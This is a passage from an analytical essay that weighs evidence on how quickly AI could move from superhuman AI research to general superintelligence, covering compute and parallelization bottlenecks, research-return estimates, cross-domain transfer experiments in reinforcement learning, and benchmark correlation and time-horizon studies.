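A multiplier of 250 is possible only if *ρ* is between about −0.125 and zero, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if *ρ* is above about −0.09. The economic estimates of *ρ* fall outside both ranges. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that their story would be much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. They are right about the last step, which a ceiling of 1,000 would lengthen by only about three days. A ceiling of 30 would lengthen it by almost three years.

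The formula also makes it hard to get a multiplier of 250 just by adding workers. In AI 2027, thirtyfold increases in both the speed and the number of workers multiply the amount of thinking by 900. With equal weights, this speeds up progress by a factor of 30 if *ρ* is zero and about 10 if it is −0.2. The rest of the 250-fold speedup has to come from better thinking.

Forethought gives that as one reason to doubt the ceiling. Economists estimated *ρ* by observing what happens when firms add workers, not when their workers become much more intelligent. The ratio of labour to capital in the data also typically varied by only about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula on changes of that size.

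Studies over longer periods tend to find values of *ρ* closer to zero, perhaps because firms gradually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. A car factory might need decades to do this, but AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. An AI company would need only one method to work, which might be predicting the behaviour of large models from very small experiments or concentrating on improvements that need hardly any experiments.

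Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the company can run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are useful, and that better algorithms don't let the company run more of these. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even as the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

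The note's most direct argument is that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and even one below 30 is hard to believe. This judgment is based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. The note also cites Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight friends, so its judgment isn't independent of the AI 2027 estimate. Forethought concludes that *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and zero. That range includes both no ceiling and a ceiling low enough to make the last step take three years.

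Direct evidence on AI companies doesn't settle whether experiments set the pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. If experiments of any size are useful, this suggests that researchers and computing power replace each other easily, and that limited computing power puts no ceiling on progress. If only experiments near the size of the largest models count, each useful experiment became more expensive, and the same data suggest that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

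Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in a single year. They warn that the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio has changed over time.

Forethought expects a shortage of chips to matter little early in an intelligence explosion, but thinks it could well matter once software has improved by a few orders of magnitude. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. The step to general superintelligence comes late in the sequence, when a shortage of chips is most likely to limit progress.

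A shortage of laboratories is harder to work around than a shortage of chips. A better algorithm lets a company run more AI experiments on its existing hardware, but it doesn't create more greenhouses or make bacteria divide faster. An AI could still design better experiments or learn to predict their results. But for the parts of chemistry and biology that depend on measurement, *ρ* is probably further below zero than it is for AI research.

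### Dividing research among more workers

Even with plenty of chips, a company might not be able to use ever more AI researchers at once. Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this can't be true, using the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

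Trammell's model adds what he calls parallelization technology, tools that allow more researchers to work usefully at the same time. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents. The pace of research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the ability to divide up their work.

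The outcome depends on how quickly this ability improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of researchers, the standard models are correct. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research could raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

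Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is right. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. He also expects the move from human to AI researchers to produce a large one-time gain, because copies of an AI can share code and results without years of education.

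Trammell's argument is a stronger objection to forecasts that rely on large numbers of AI researchers than to the AI 2027 estimate of the last step, which relies mainly on better research taste. He says that more intelligent AI could speed up research in ways that his limit on numbers doesn't cover. Developers might also make a group of AI researchers more varied in their thinking than any human team, although he considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation.

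But part of his argument applies however good the researchers are. Many computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones have finished, so extra chips can't shorten a run indefinitely, though they do let a company train more models at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the largest training runs can take three months or more. One run of that length would take longer than the entire last step in the AI 2027 calculation.

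Developers can get around this by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods that reach the same ability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go. The AI 2027 story avoids the problem because Agent-5 becomes generally superintelligent without a successor. If that last step required a new model, it could happen in two months only if training had become much faster than it is now.

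### What the measured returns imply

Chan and colleagues include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They think an intelligence explosion is possible, based on the existing evidence. Their argument depends on *r*, the measure of returns to research that the AI 2027 estimate also uses. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

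They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On average, each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half. This assumes that AI has fully automated the research and that neither data nor computing power slows it.

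The estimates are uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three allow for progress that slows down. Chan and colleagues explain that the values could be too high because AI companies were rapidly adding chips during the period the data cover, and some of the improvement credited to software may have required the extra chips. The values could also be too low because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

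The values are all well below the *r* of about 4 in the AI 2027 estimate. By the arithmetic behind that estimate, the last step would need about 1,500 years of human-only work at an *r* of 1.9, compared with 80 in the forecasters' central case. At the same multipliers, the step would take two and a half years, or about 50 years at an *r* of 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland would object, as they do to Davidson's values, that such estimates leave out entirely new abilities. Chan and colleagues agree that nobody knows how best to combine new abilities and greater efficiency in one measure.

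Growth models are also least reliable at the speeds that matter for the last step. Economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few percent a year. The calculation by Chan and colleagues, if extended, would reach infinite speed about two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. They warn that such models break down when labour becomes extremely abundant, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited. The calculation is therefore better evidence that research could accelerate than that it could reach 250 or 2,000 times human speed.

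Chan and colleagues treat data as a separate limit that varies greatly between fields. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics, coding and AI research, models can learn from their own attempts because tests quickly show which ones succeed. In biology, progress may depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, less clear or more expensive.

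For this reason, they consider it possible that AI will become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally, which would make the last step long even after a rapid intelligence explosion. They mention this as one of several uncertainties and don't estimate how likely it is or how long the gap might be. Their reasoning is still the clearest case in this literature for a long last step, because many of the fields AI would still have to master lack the fast feedback that helps it improve itself.

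### Becoming superintelligent and using superintelligence

Many of the obstacles above would slow a superintelligence's achievements without delaying its arrival. Most definitions of ASI compare an AI with the best humans, so an AI could meet them without curing ageing or building a commercial fusion plant, which no human has done. An AI is a superhuman biologist if it interprets evidence, designs experiments and predicts their results far better than any human biologist. It could reach that level years before its first long experiment ends.

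Kelly's examples are therefore mostly about what an AI could achieve with its abilities. Even if he is right that an AI couldn't extend human life without generations of experiments, the AI could still be far better than every human at planning them. Amodei's tenfold speedup in biology is also about what an AI could achieve, since he assumes an AI that is already very capable and asks how fast it could make discoveries. Chan and colleagues say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would take time. Most of the speed limits Narayanan lists concern products, users and institutions.

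Other obstacles would delay superintelligence itself. Algorithms would improve more slowly if chips for experiments were scarce or if researchers couldn't divide the work among themselves. The AI would also learn more slowly wherever human experts know something important that they have never recorded.

A slow experiment can belong in either group. If a doctor already knows enough to choose the best treatment, a trial of a new drug delays only the benefit to patients. If the AI needs the trial's results before it can choose treatments better than the doctor, the trial is part of the final step.

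Narayanan and Kapoor also question how far AI can surpass people at some tasks, which is a separate issue from speed. In AI as Normal Technology, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasters already get nearly everything they can from the available data, and the rest is chance. Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training, which keep improving, as well as biology.

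If they are right about even one such task, no AI could meet the strictest definition of ASI, though one could still meet the 95% version despite a few exceptions. The prediction is also consistent with AI outdoing people in fields with more to discover, such as chemistry and mathematics.

Narayanan's most serious objection to a short last step is the argument about learning inside real organisations. Cotra suggested that AI might learn general skills from games, code and other simulated work, then apply them where data are hard to collect. Narayanan agreed that substantial generalisation of this kind, or convincing simulations, would count against his view. Cotra worries that AI companies could build a very flexible learner almost entirely from simulated work before deploying it. The AI would then need only a little practice in each new profession, and the pace of real organisations would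 hardly delay it.

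## Training experiments on transfer between fields

Researchers can partly test whether an AI that learned from code and simulated work would need only a little practice in a new profession. They can train a model in one field and compare its scores in other fields before and after the training. So far, part of the improvement usually carries over to some other fields, but some training makes a model worse at nearly everything else.

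### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. When answers are checkable, a program does the scoring. For example, a model might write 16 solutions to a mathematics problem. The program gives a solution 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common method then compares each score with the group's average:

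*advantage* = (*score* − *group mean*) / *group standard deviation*

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the correct solutions and less like the wrong ones. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, but it has to succeed sometimes, because it learns nothing if all 16 attempts get the same score. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that with eight attempts per task and a 5% chance of success on each, all eight get the same score on about two thirds of tasks.

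Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check answers quickly and with little computation, either by comparing a number with the known answer or by running code against a set of tests. Contests and coding websites also supply many problems. Answers to science questions are harder to check. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) had to use a second AI model to judge whether an open-ended answer matched the reference.

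The main alternative is imitation training, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions by a person or a stronger model.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains in mathematics had not transferred to other fields. To find out why, they trained copies of one model on mathematics only. The model was Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One copy learned by reinforcement, and another by imitating step-by-step solutions from a larger Qwen model.

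| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 28% | 54% | 50% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 30% | 41% | 22% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 43% | 58% | 56% |
| Tests that need little reasoning (average of four) | 46% | 53% | 21% |

Training by imitation improved the model's mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but it badly damaged the model's programming and its ability to follow instructions. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less than imitation did, which probably left more of its other abilities intact.

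They summarise transfer with an index, the average percentage gain on other tests divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For reasoning tests outside mathematics, the index is about 80%, but this depends on one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that test, the index is about 15%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 on ACPBench for the same untrained model. Much of the apparent gain in planning may therefore have come from something simpler, such as giving answers in the required form.

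### A worked transfer ratio

A simpler measure, the transfer ratio, is the gain in the target field divided by the gain in the trained field, both in percentage points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with 48,000 problems, using the same Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Qwen's average on four mathematics tests rose 12.05 points, from 28.80 to 40.85. Its average on three programming tests rose 2.77 points, from 20.60 to 23.37. Qwen's transfer ratio from mathematics to programming is therefore 2.77/12.05, or about 0.23.

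| Target field | Qwen: gain in points | Qwen: transfer ratio | Gemma: gain in points | Gemma: transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (the trained field) | +12.1 | 1 | +2.2 | 1 |
| Programming | +2.8 | 0.23 | +0.4 | 0.18 |
| Knowledge and planning | +2.7 | 0.23 | −0.4 | −0.17 |
| General abilities (five tests) | −3.2 | −0.26 | −2.7 | −1.24 |

The last row leaves out a sixth test, CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage. Qwen's score on it rose from 12% to 54%, which again may reflect the form of the answers more than understanding. Including CoQA would change Qwen's ratio in that row from −0.26 to +0.36. Gemma's ratios are also unstable, because Gemma gained so little in mathematics that small changes elsewhere produce large ratios.

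Most of the measured gain was in mathematics, whereas the AI 2027 estimate allows only half a jump for everything that fails to transfer from AI research. A ratio of 0.23 doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's new skill carried over, though, because points on different tests don't measure equal amounts of ability.

Some direct training in the target field made a large difference. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. This copy gained 5.5 points in programming, about twice as much as the copy trained on mathematics alone, and 19 points in mathematics, compared with 12.

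### Which fields gain from training elsewhere

Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time, then tested them on all six fields in the study. The fields were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model works out what a program would do without running it. Training in other fields substantially improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but performance in logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only after training on problems from the same field.

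They suggest that the models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning training brought that knowledge out. The models had seen much less of the other three fields and had to learn them. On a logic grid called Zebra Puzzle, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on all six fields scored 45%, while two models of the same size trained mainly on mathematics scored about 1%.

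If this explanation is right, training in other fields should improve models' legal research, because they have read an enormous amount of legal writing. They would probably need separate training to judge a juror's mood.

Which fields need their own data may depend on the model, however. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in smaller models, training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Mathematics was among the fields that helped the others least, although companies and researchers rely on it most.

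In the experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, transfer was weaker on the harder tests within each field. Compared with training on a mixture, training on harder mathematics problems raised scores on AIME, a difficult school competition, by 5.9 points but lowered scores on a basic programming test by 9.2 points. This is a bad sign for the last step, which ends well above the human level, although results on a harder table test went the other way.

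Training one model on all six fields avoided much of the trouble. That model usually did as well in each field as a model that specialised in it, and sometimes better. The order of training can matter too. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model that learned mathematics, logic and science averaged 70% accuracy with the best order and 56% with the worst. An AI company could therefore avoid relying on transfer by training on many fields together, if it has suitable tasks and ways to score them.

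### Whether training adds skills or brings them out

A model that improves in an untrained field may have learned something new, or may have become more likely to use a method it already had. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this by giving models 1,024 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. After training, the model used good methods more often but had lost some rare ones. On BoxNet, a task the untrained model seldom solved, both measures rose, from 4% to 10% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024.

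They explain these results with a simple theory in which a model chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose an untrained model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Mathematics training favours A and B equally and drops C, so the model then uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. On a legal problem, the chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 30% to 37.5% if only B works, but falls from 20% to zero if only C works.

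If training only redistributed strategies in this way, it could not take a model far beyond the best lawyers, because that would require strategies the model didn't have. But about 13% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that did not appear in the model's 16 attempts at the same question before training. Some of these approaches may have been rare before training rather than new. AI's recent mathematical discoveries also suggest that training on a much larger scale can do more than redistribute strategies.

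### Long tasks with many steps

Most jobs involve a series of actions, so tests in which AI agents use tools and respond to results resemble professional work more than exam questions do. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in one simulated setting and tested it in others. Training on household tasks raised the model's success rate on them by 47 percentage points but cut its success rate on web shopping from 34% to 15%. Training on web shopping similarly reduced its success on household tasks.

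Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, harmed other skills less than training in the more realistic household simulator. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Sokoban requiring longer plans and giving the model more information to sort through at each step. When they added irrelevant details to the household descriptions, the shopping score fell only to 24%. They regard their explanation as suggestive because they had just four settings, but it gives some support to the idea that a company could design environments to teach general skills.

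Results from larger models seem to support the forecasters more. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the ability to change real software, rose by 5.8 points. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which describes the same training, also reports gains on four other outside tests.

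Ritchie and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training and found that the model had become better at choosing goals, keeping track of relevant information, remembering the larger aim and checking that it had finished. These habits would be useful in almost any profession. But the model was first trained to imitate a teacher model, so some of the improvement might have come from the teacher. Surge AI, the company behind the study, sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

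Mehta and colleagues, also at Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks using only reinforcement learning. The model improved on all six outside tests. On SWE-Marathon, it completed 5 of 20 software projects, up from 1. These projects can take an expert up to 400 hours, and none of the training tasks were nearly that long.

In one case, the untrained model wrongly treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then checked its program against data that contained the same mistake. The trained model constructed a problem with a known two-dimensional answer and used it to find an error. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new subject knowledge. A lawyer also needs to check an argument against something other than the assumptions behind it. But these tests all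 had precise instructions and automatic grading, which most legal work lacks.

Broad training may explain part of the difference from the Meta results. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large Chinese model, found that reinforcement learning on varied, automatically generated tasks improved the model's use of tools in unfamiliar settings. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), training on four of eight kinds of command-line work did about as well overall as training on all eight, and training on just two improved performance on some of the others. But all eight involved the same kind of computer interface. *Gym-V* (2026), which trained models on visual tasks, found that skills seldom carried over from one multi-step game to another.

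### Fields without checkable answers

Developers can train a model on open-ended work by having another model score its answers. One kind of scorer is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Another uses a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics problems, scored by a program, with training the same model by the same method on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model. Mathematics training raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, from 4% to 30%, while chat training raised it to 61%. On a standard mathematics test, the model scored 79.2% after chat training, almost as high as the 79.8% it scored after mathematics training.

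Transfer was much better from open-ended work to checkable work than from checkable work to open-ended work, and the second direction matters most for the last step. Another AI model assigned the conversation scores, but a separate test that controlled for the length and formatting of answers also showed a gap. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't reward a model for writing clearly, anticipating objections or judging what a client wants.

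*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports more hopeful evidence of transfer between professions. A 27-billion-parameter model trained with rubrics on medical questions gained 10.3 points on a hard medical test and 5.6 points on legal tasks, a transfer ratio of about 0.54. It also gained 13.2 points on chemistry tasks. The tests grade written answers against lists of requirements, so the model may have learned mainly to write more complete answers, though thoroughness is part of good legal advice.

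The experiment closest to the final step trained models to write research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used AI to extract a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of thousands of published papers. They trained separate copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on machine learning, medicine and a mixture of quantitative sciences. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans against the requirements.

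Twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from a model before and after it was trained on machine learning. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, although they found them less clear and less feasible. Skills also carried over between fields. A model trained on medical plans scored 15% better than the original model on machine learning and 17.5% better on quantitative sciences, where it beat the model trained on those sciences.

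The clearest gains run from medicine to AI research, whereas the final step runs from AI research to other fields. The grades across fields also came from AI models, which agreed only modestly with the human experts, and nobody carried out the plans. Late in training, scores from the model's own grader kept improving, but scores from a stronger grader stopped improving. Goel and colleagues think the training may have brought out a planning ability the model already had. Their experiment is evidence that a general sense of what makes a plan rigorous can transfer between fields, but it leaves out running experiments and learning from failures, which take up much of a researcher's time.

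*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) comes closer to AI research as people practise it. Its models trained on 555 automatically generated environments for machine learning research and improved on two other sets of machine learning tasks. A direct test of the step from AI research to general superintelligence would also evaluate such models on medical or legal tasks.

### Real events as answers

In fields such as politics and economics, a model can be trained on questions about future events, because the answers can be checked later even though nobody knows them in advance. The model gives a probability for an event, and once the event has or hasn't happened, its reward depends on the squared error, known as the Brier score. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

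Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and it made better forecasts than a Qwen model seven times its size. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web before answering more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket, with filters to hide later information. Its calibration, meaning how well its probabilities matched what happened, improved by 30 to 40%. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. That lead is too small to mean much, but training on a single skill had allowed a small model to catch up with a far more capable one.

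Both projects trained the model directly on forecasting, so they support building new training environments but aren't evidence of transfer from mathematics. Old events also let a model practise on years of history in days. Live events remove the risk that the answer was in the model's training data, but training has to wait for the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores each prediction and updates the model once the outcome is known. As with court verdicts, learning to predict elections wouldn't teach a model how to win them.

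### Transfer above the human level

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 35 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best current systems. Larger models may transfer skills better, as the Surge AI results suggest, but Surge AI also used different tasks and training methods, so size may not be the reason. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found much the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but a size difference of about four times is too small to support confident predictions about a superintelligent AI researcher.

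Nearly all the tests are also written or done on a computer. None measures whether a model can cross-examine a frightened witness or work out why a chemical reaction failed in a real laboratory. A high transfer ratio on written legal questions would be evidence about the part of a lawyer's work that resembles an exam.

The gap in ability is harder to bridge with further experiments of this kind. The models mostly moved from poor to fair, or from fair to good, in fields where people already know what good work looks like. Gains from habits learned in another field, such as checking one's work, might run out before an AI surpassed the best lawyers, who already have those habits. But an AI with far better judgment than any human might transfer much more than today's models do, because it could work out a new field's principles for itself.

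Researchers could look for a trend by measuring transfer ratios at several skill levels in both fields. Above the best human level, though, they would face the evaluation problem that Genewein and colleagues describe.

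## How evenly AI ability has grown across fields

Most experiments on transfer train small models on one or two fields. AI companies spend far more to train their commercial systems on many fields at once, and those systems' abilities look more even across fields. On most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), scores in different fields have risen together. But the same systems still fail at most paid freelance projects. In 2026, AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics but fell well short of one human paper on how to train AI.

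### One factor behind many scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared part of their scores *g*. Researchers look for an equivalent in AI models with a technique called principal component analysis. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If *z*₁ is how far a model scores above or below the average on the first benchmark, *z*₂ the same for the second, and so on, they calculate one number for each model:

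*g* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

They choose the weights *w*, whose squares must add up to one, so that the weighted sum *g* varies as much as possible across models. This *g* is the first component. They then remove it from the scores, look for a second component in what is left, and repeat.

How much of the variation the first component explains depends on how strongly the benchmarks are correlated. If every pair of *n* benchmarks had the same correlation *c*, the share explained would be (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*. For 17 benchmarks, the share would be 6% if *c* were zero and 75% if *c* were 0.73.

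In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. A model that scores higher than others on science will therefore usually score higher on fixing software too.

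The second component was only slightly larger than random numbers would produce. It separates models that are good at operating a computer from models that are good at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The remaining components were no larger than chance would produce.

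The remainder is therefore a mixture of noise and strengths specific to a few tests, and the method can't separate the two. Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in its table with estimates based on similar models, which may make the models look more consistent than they are.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern with a simpler method. It ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks, and the median correlation between the rankings was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank in other categories almost as well as in the same category.

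But some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A large model from 2025 outperforms a small one from 2019 at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks that cover both years will correlate. Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested strongly affects the correlations it found.

The number of factors also depends on which tests and models researchers choose. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilic found one.

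Epoch AI considers the agreement strong enough to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI says it combines 41 benchmarks, using the scores of models tested on several of them to work out how hard each one is. The index's units have no fixed meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to an IQ scale, where equal differences in score are not necessarily equal differences in ability.

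A strong common factor doesn't make a system general in the sense needed for the last step, because general superintelligence is defined by the number of abilities a system has. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A model could lead on all 41 benchmarks and still be useless in a courtroom, and this wouldn't show up in any analysis of those scores.

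### Why scores can rise together without a common cause

Suppose a company makes four models in a row and puts the same extra effort into mathematics and law each time. The mathematics scores are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the law scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variation, yet the mathematics training may have done nothing for law. If the company stopped training on law, the law score might keep rising with the mathematics score or stay at 40, and the four pairs of scores are not enough to tell which would happen.

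Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want versatile models. The assumption that most skills transfer from AI research fits the deep world. Released models are poor evidence for this assumption because their developers rarely stop training on other fields the way the company in the example stopped training on law.

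Epoch AI regards the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, though they might do that even if skills transferred well.

One way to tell the two worlds apart would be to test whether the models with the best general scores also do best at an unusual task that developers have not trained them on. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Still, two of Epoch AI's game tests gave very different results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at basic difficulty. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reports that leading models scored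 far below expert humans at *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, and did not improve over 30 playthroughs.

The board game is a small test, but it bears directly on the last step to general superintelligence. AI Futures Project's definition allows an AI three months to prepare for a job, and that time helps a system much more if it improves with practice. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) might well fix AI's weakness at learning from practice, but a rising ECI alone would not show that this had happened.

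The last step could also be short in the contingent world. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle stops developers from training on everything if they have the right data and enough computing power. Each gain would need its own work, but a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) could do much of it very quickly. It would be slowest in fields where it couldn't generate the exercises and grade the answers itself.

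### Task lengths in different fields

Percentage scores are hard to compare between fields, because 60% on one test may be harder to get than 90% on another. METR instead measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in working time for a human professional, at which the AI succeeds half the time. For a task of length *t* and an AI with a horizon of *h*, the chance of success is roughly:

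*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*β* × log₂(*t*/*h*)))

The slope *β* averages about 0.6 on METR's software and research tasks. An AI with a one-hour horizon would therefore complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 65% of half-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks and some data on Tesla's self-driving software. Its results are now dated, but they show how uneven AI ability was across fields when AI Futures Project published AI 2027.

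| Field | Time horizon, early 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Self-driving | Measured by a different method | Doubled about every 20 months |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But it had few benchmarks from fields where AI is weak, and benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also the easiest to train on. Its benchmarks mostly left out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

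The forecasters can accept large differences between fields, such as the two-year gap in computer use, and still expect a short final step. At 250 times the current pace, an AI company would close a two-year gap in about three days, but only if the weak field improves through the kind of research that AI speeds up. Computer use may be such a field, since one benchmark's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and a company can train its AI to click on simulated screens. A gap that closes only as people collect more data would not shrink as quickly.

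The best models have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on METR's choices of method. METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

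Self-driving, the slowest-improving field in the comparison, has also advanced. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment, though robots still struggle in unstructured settings.

### Paid remote work

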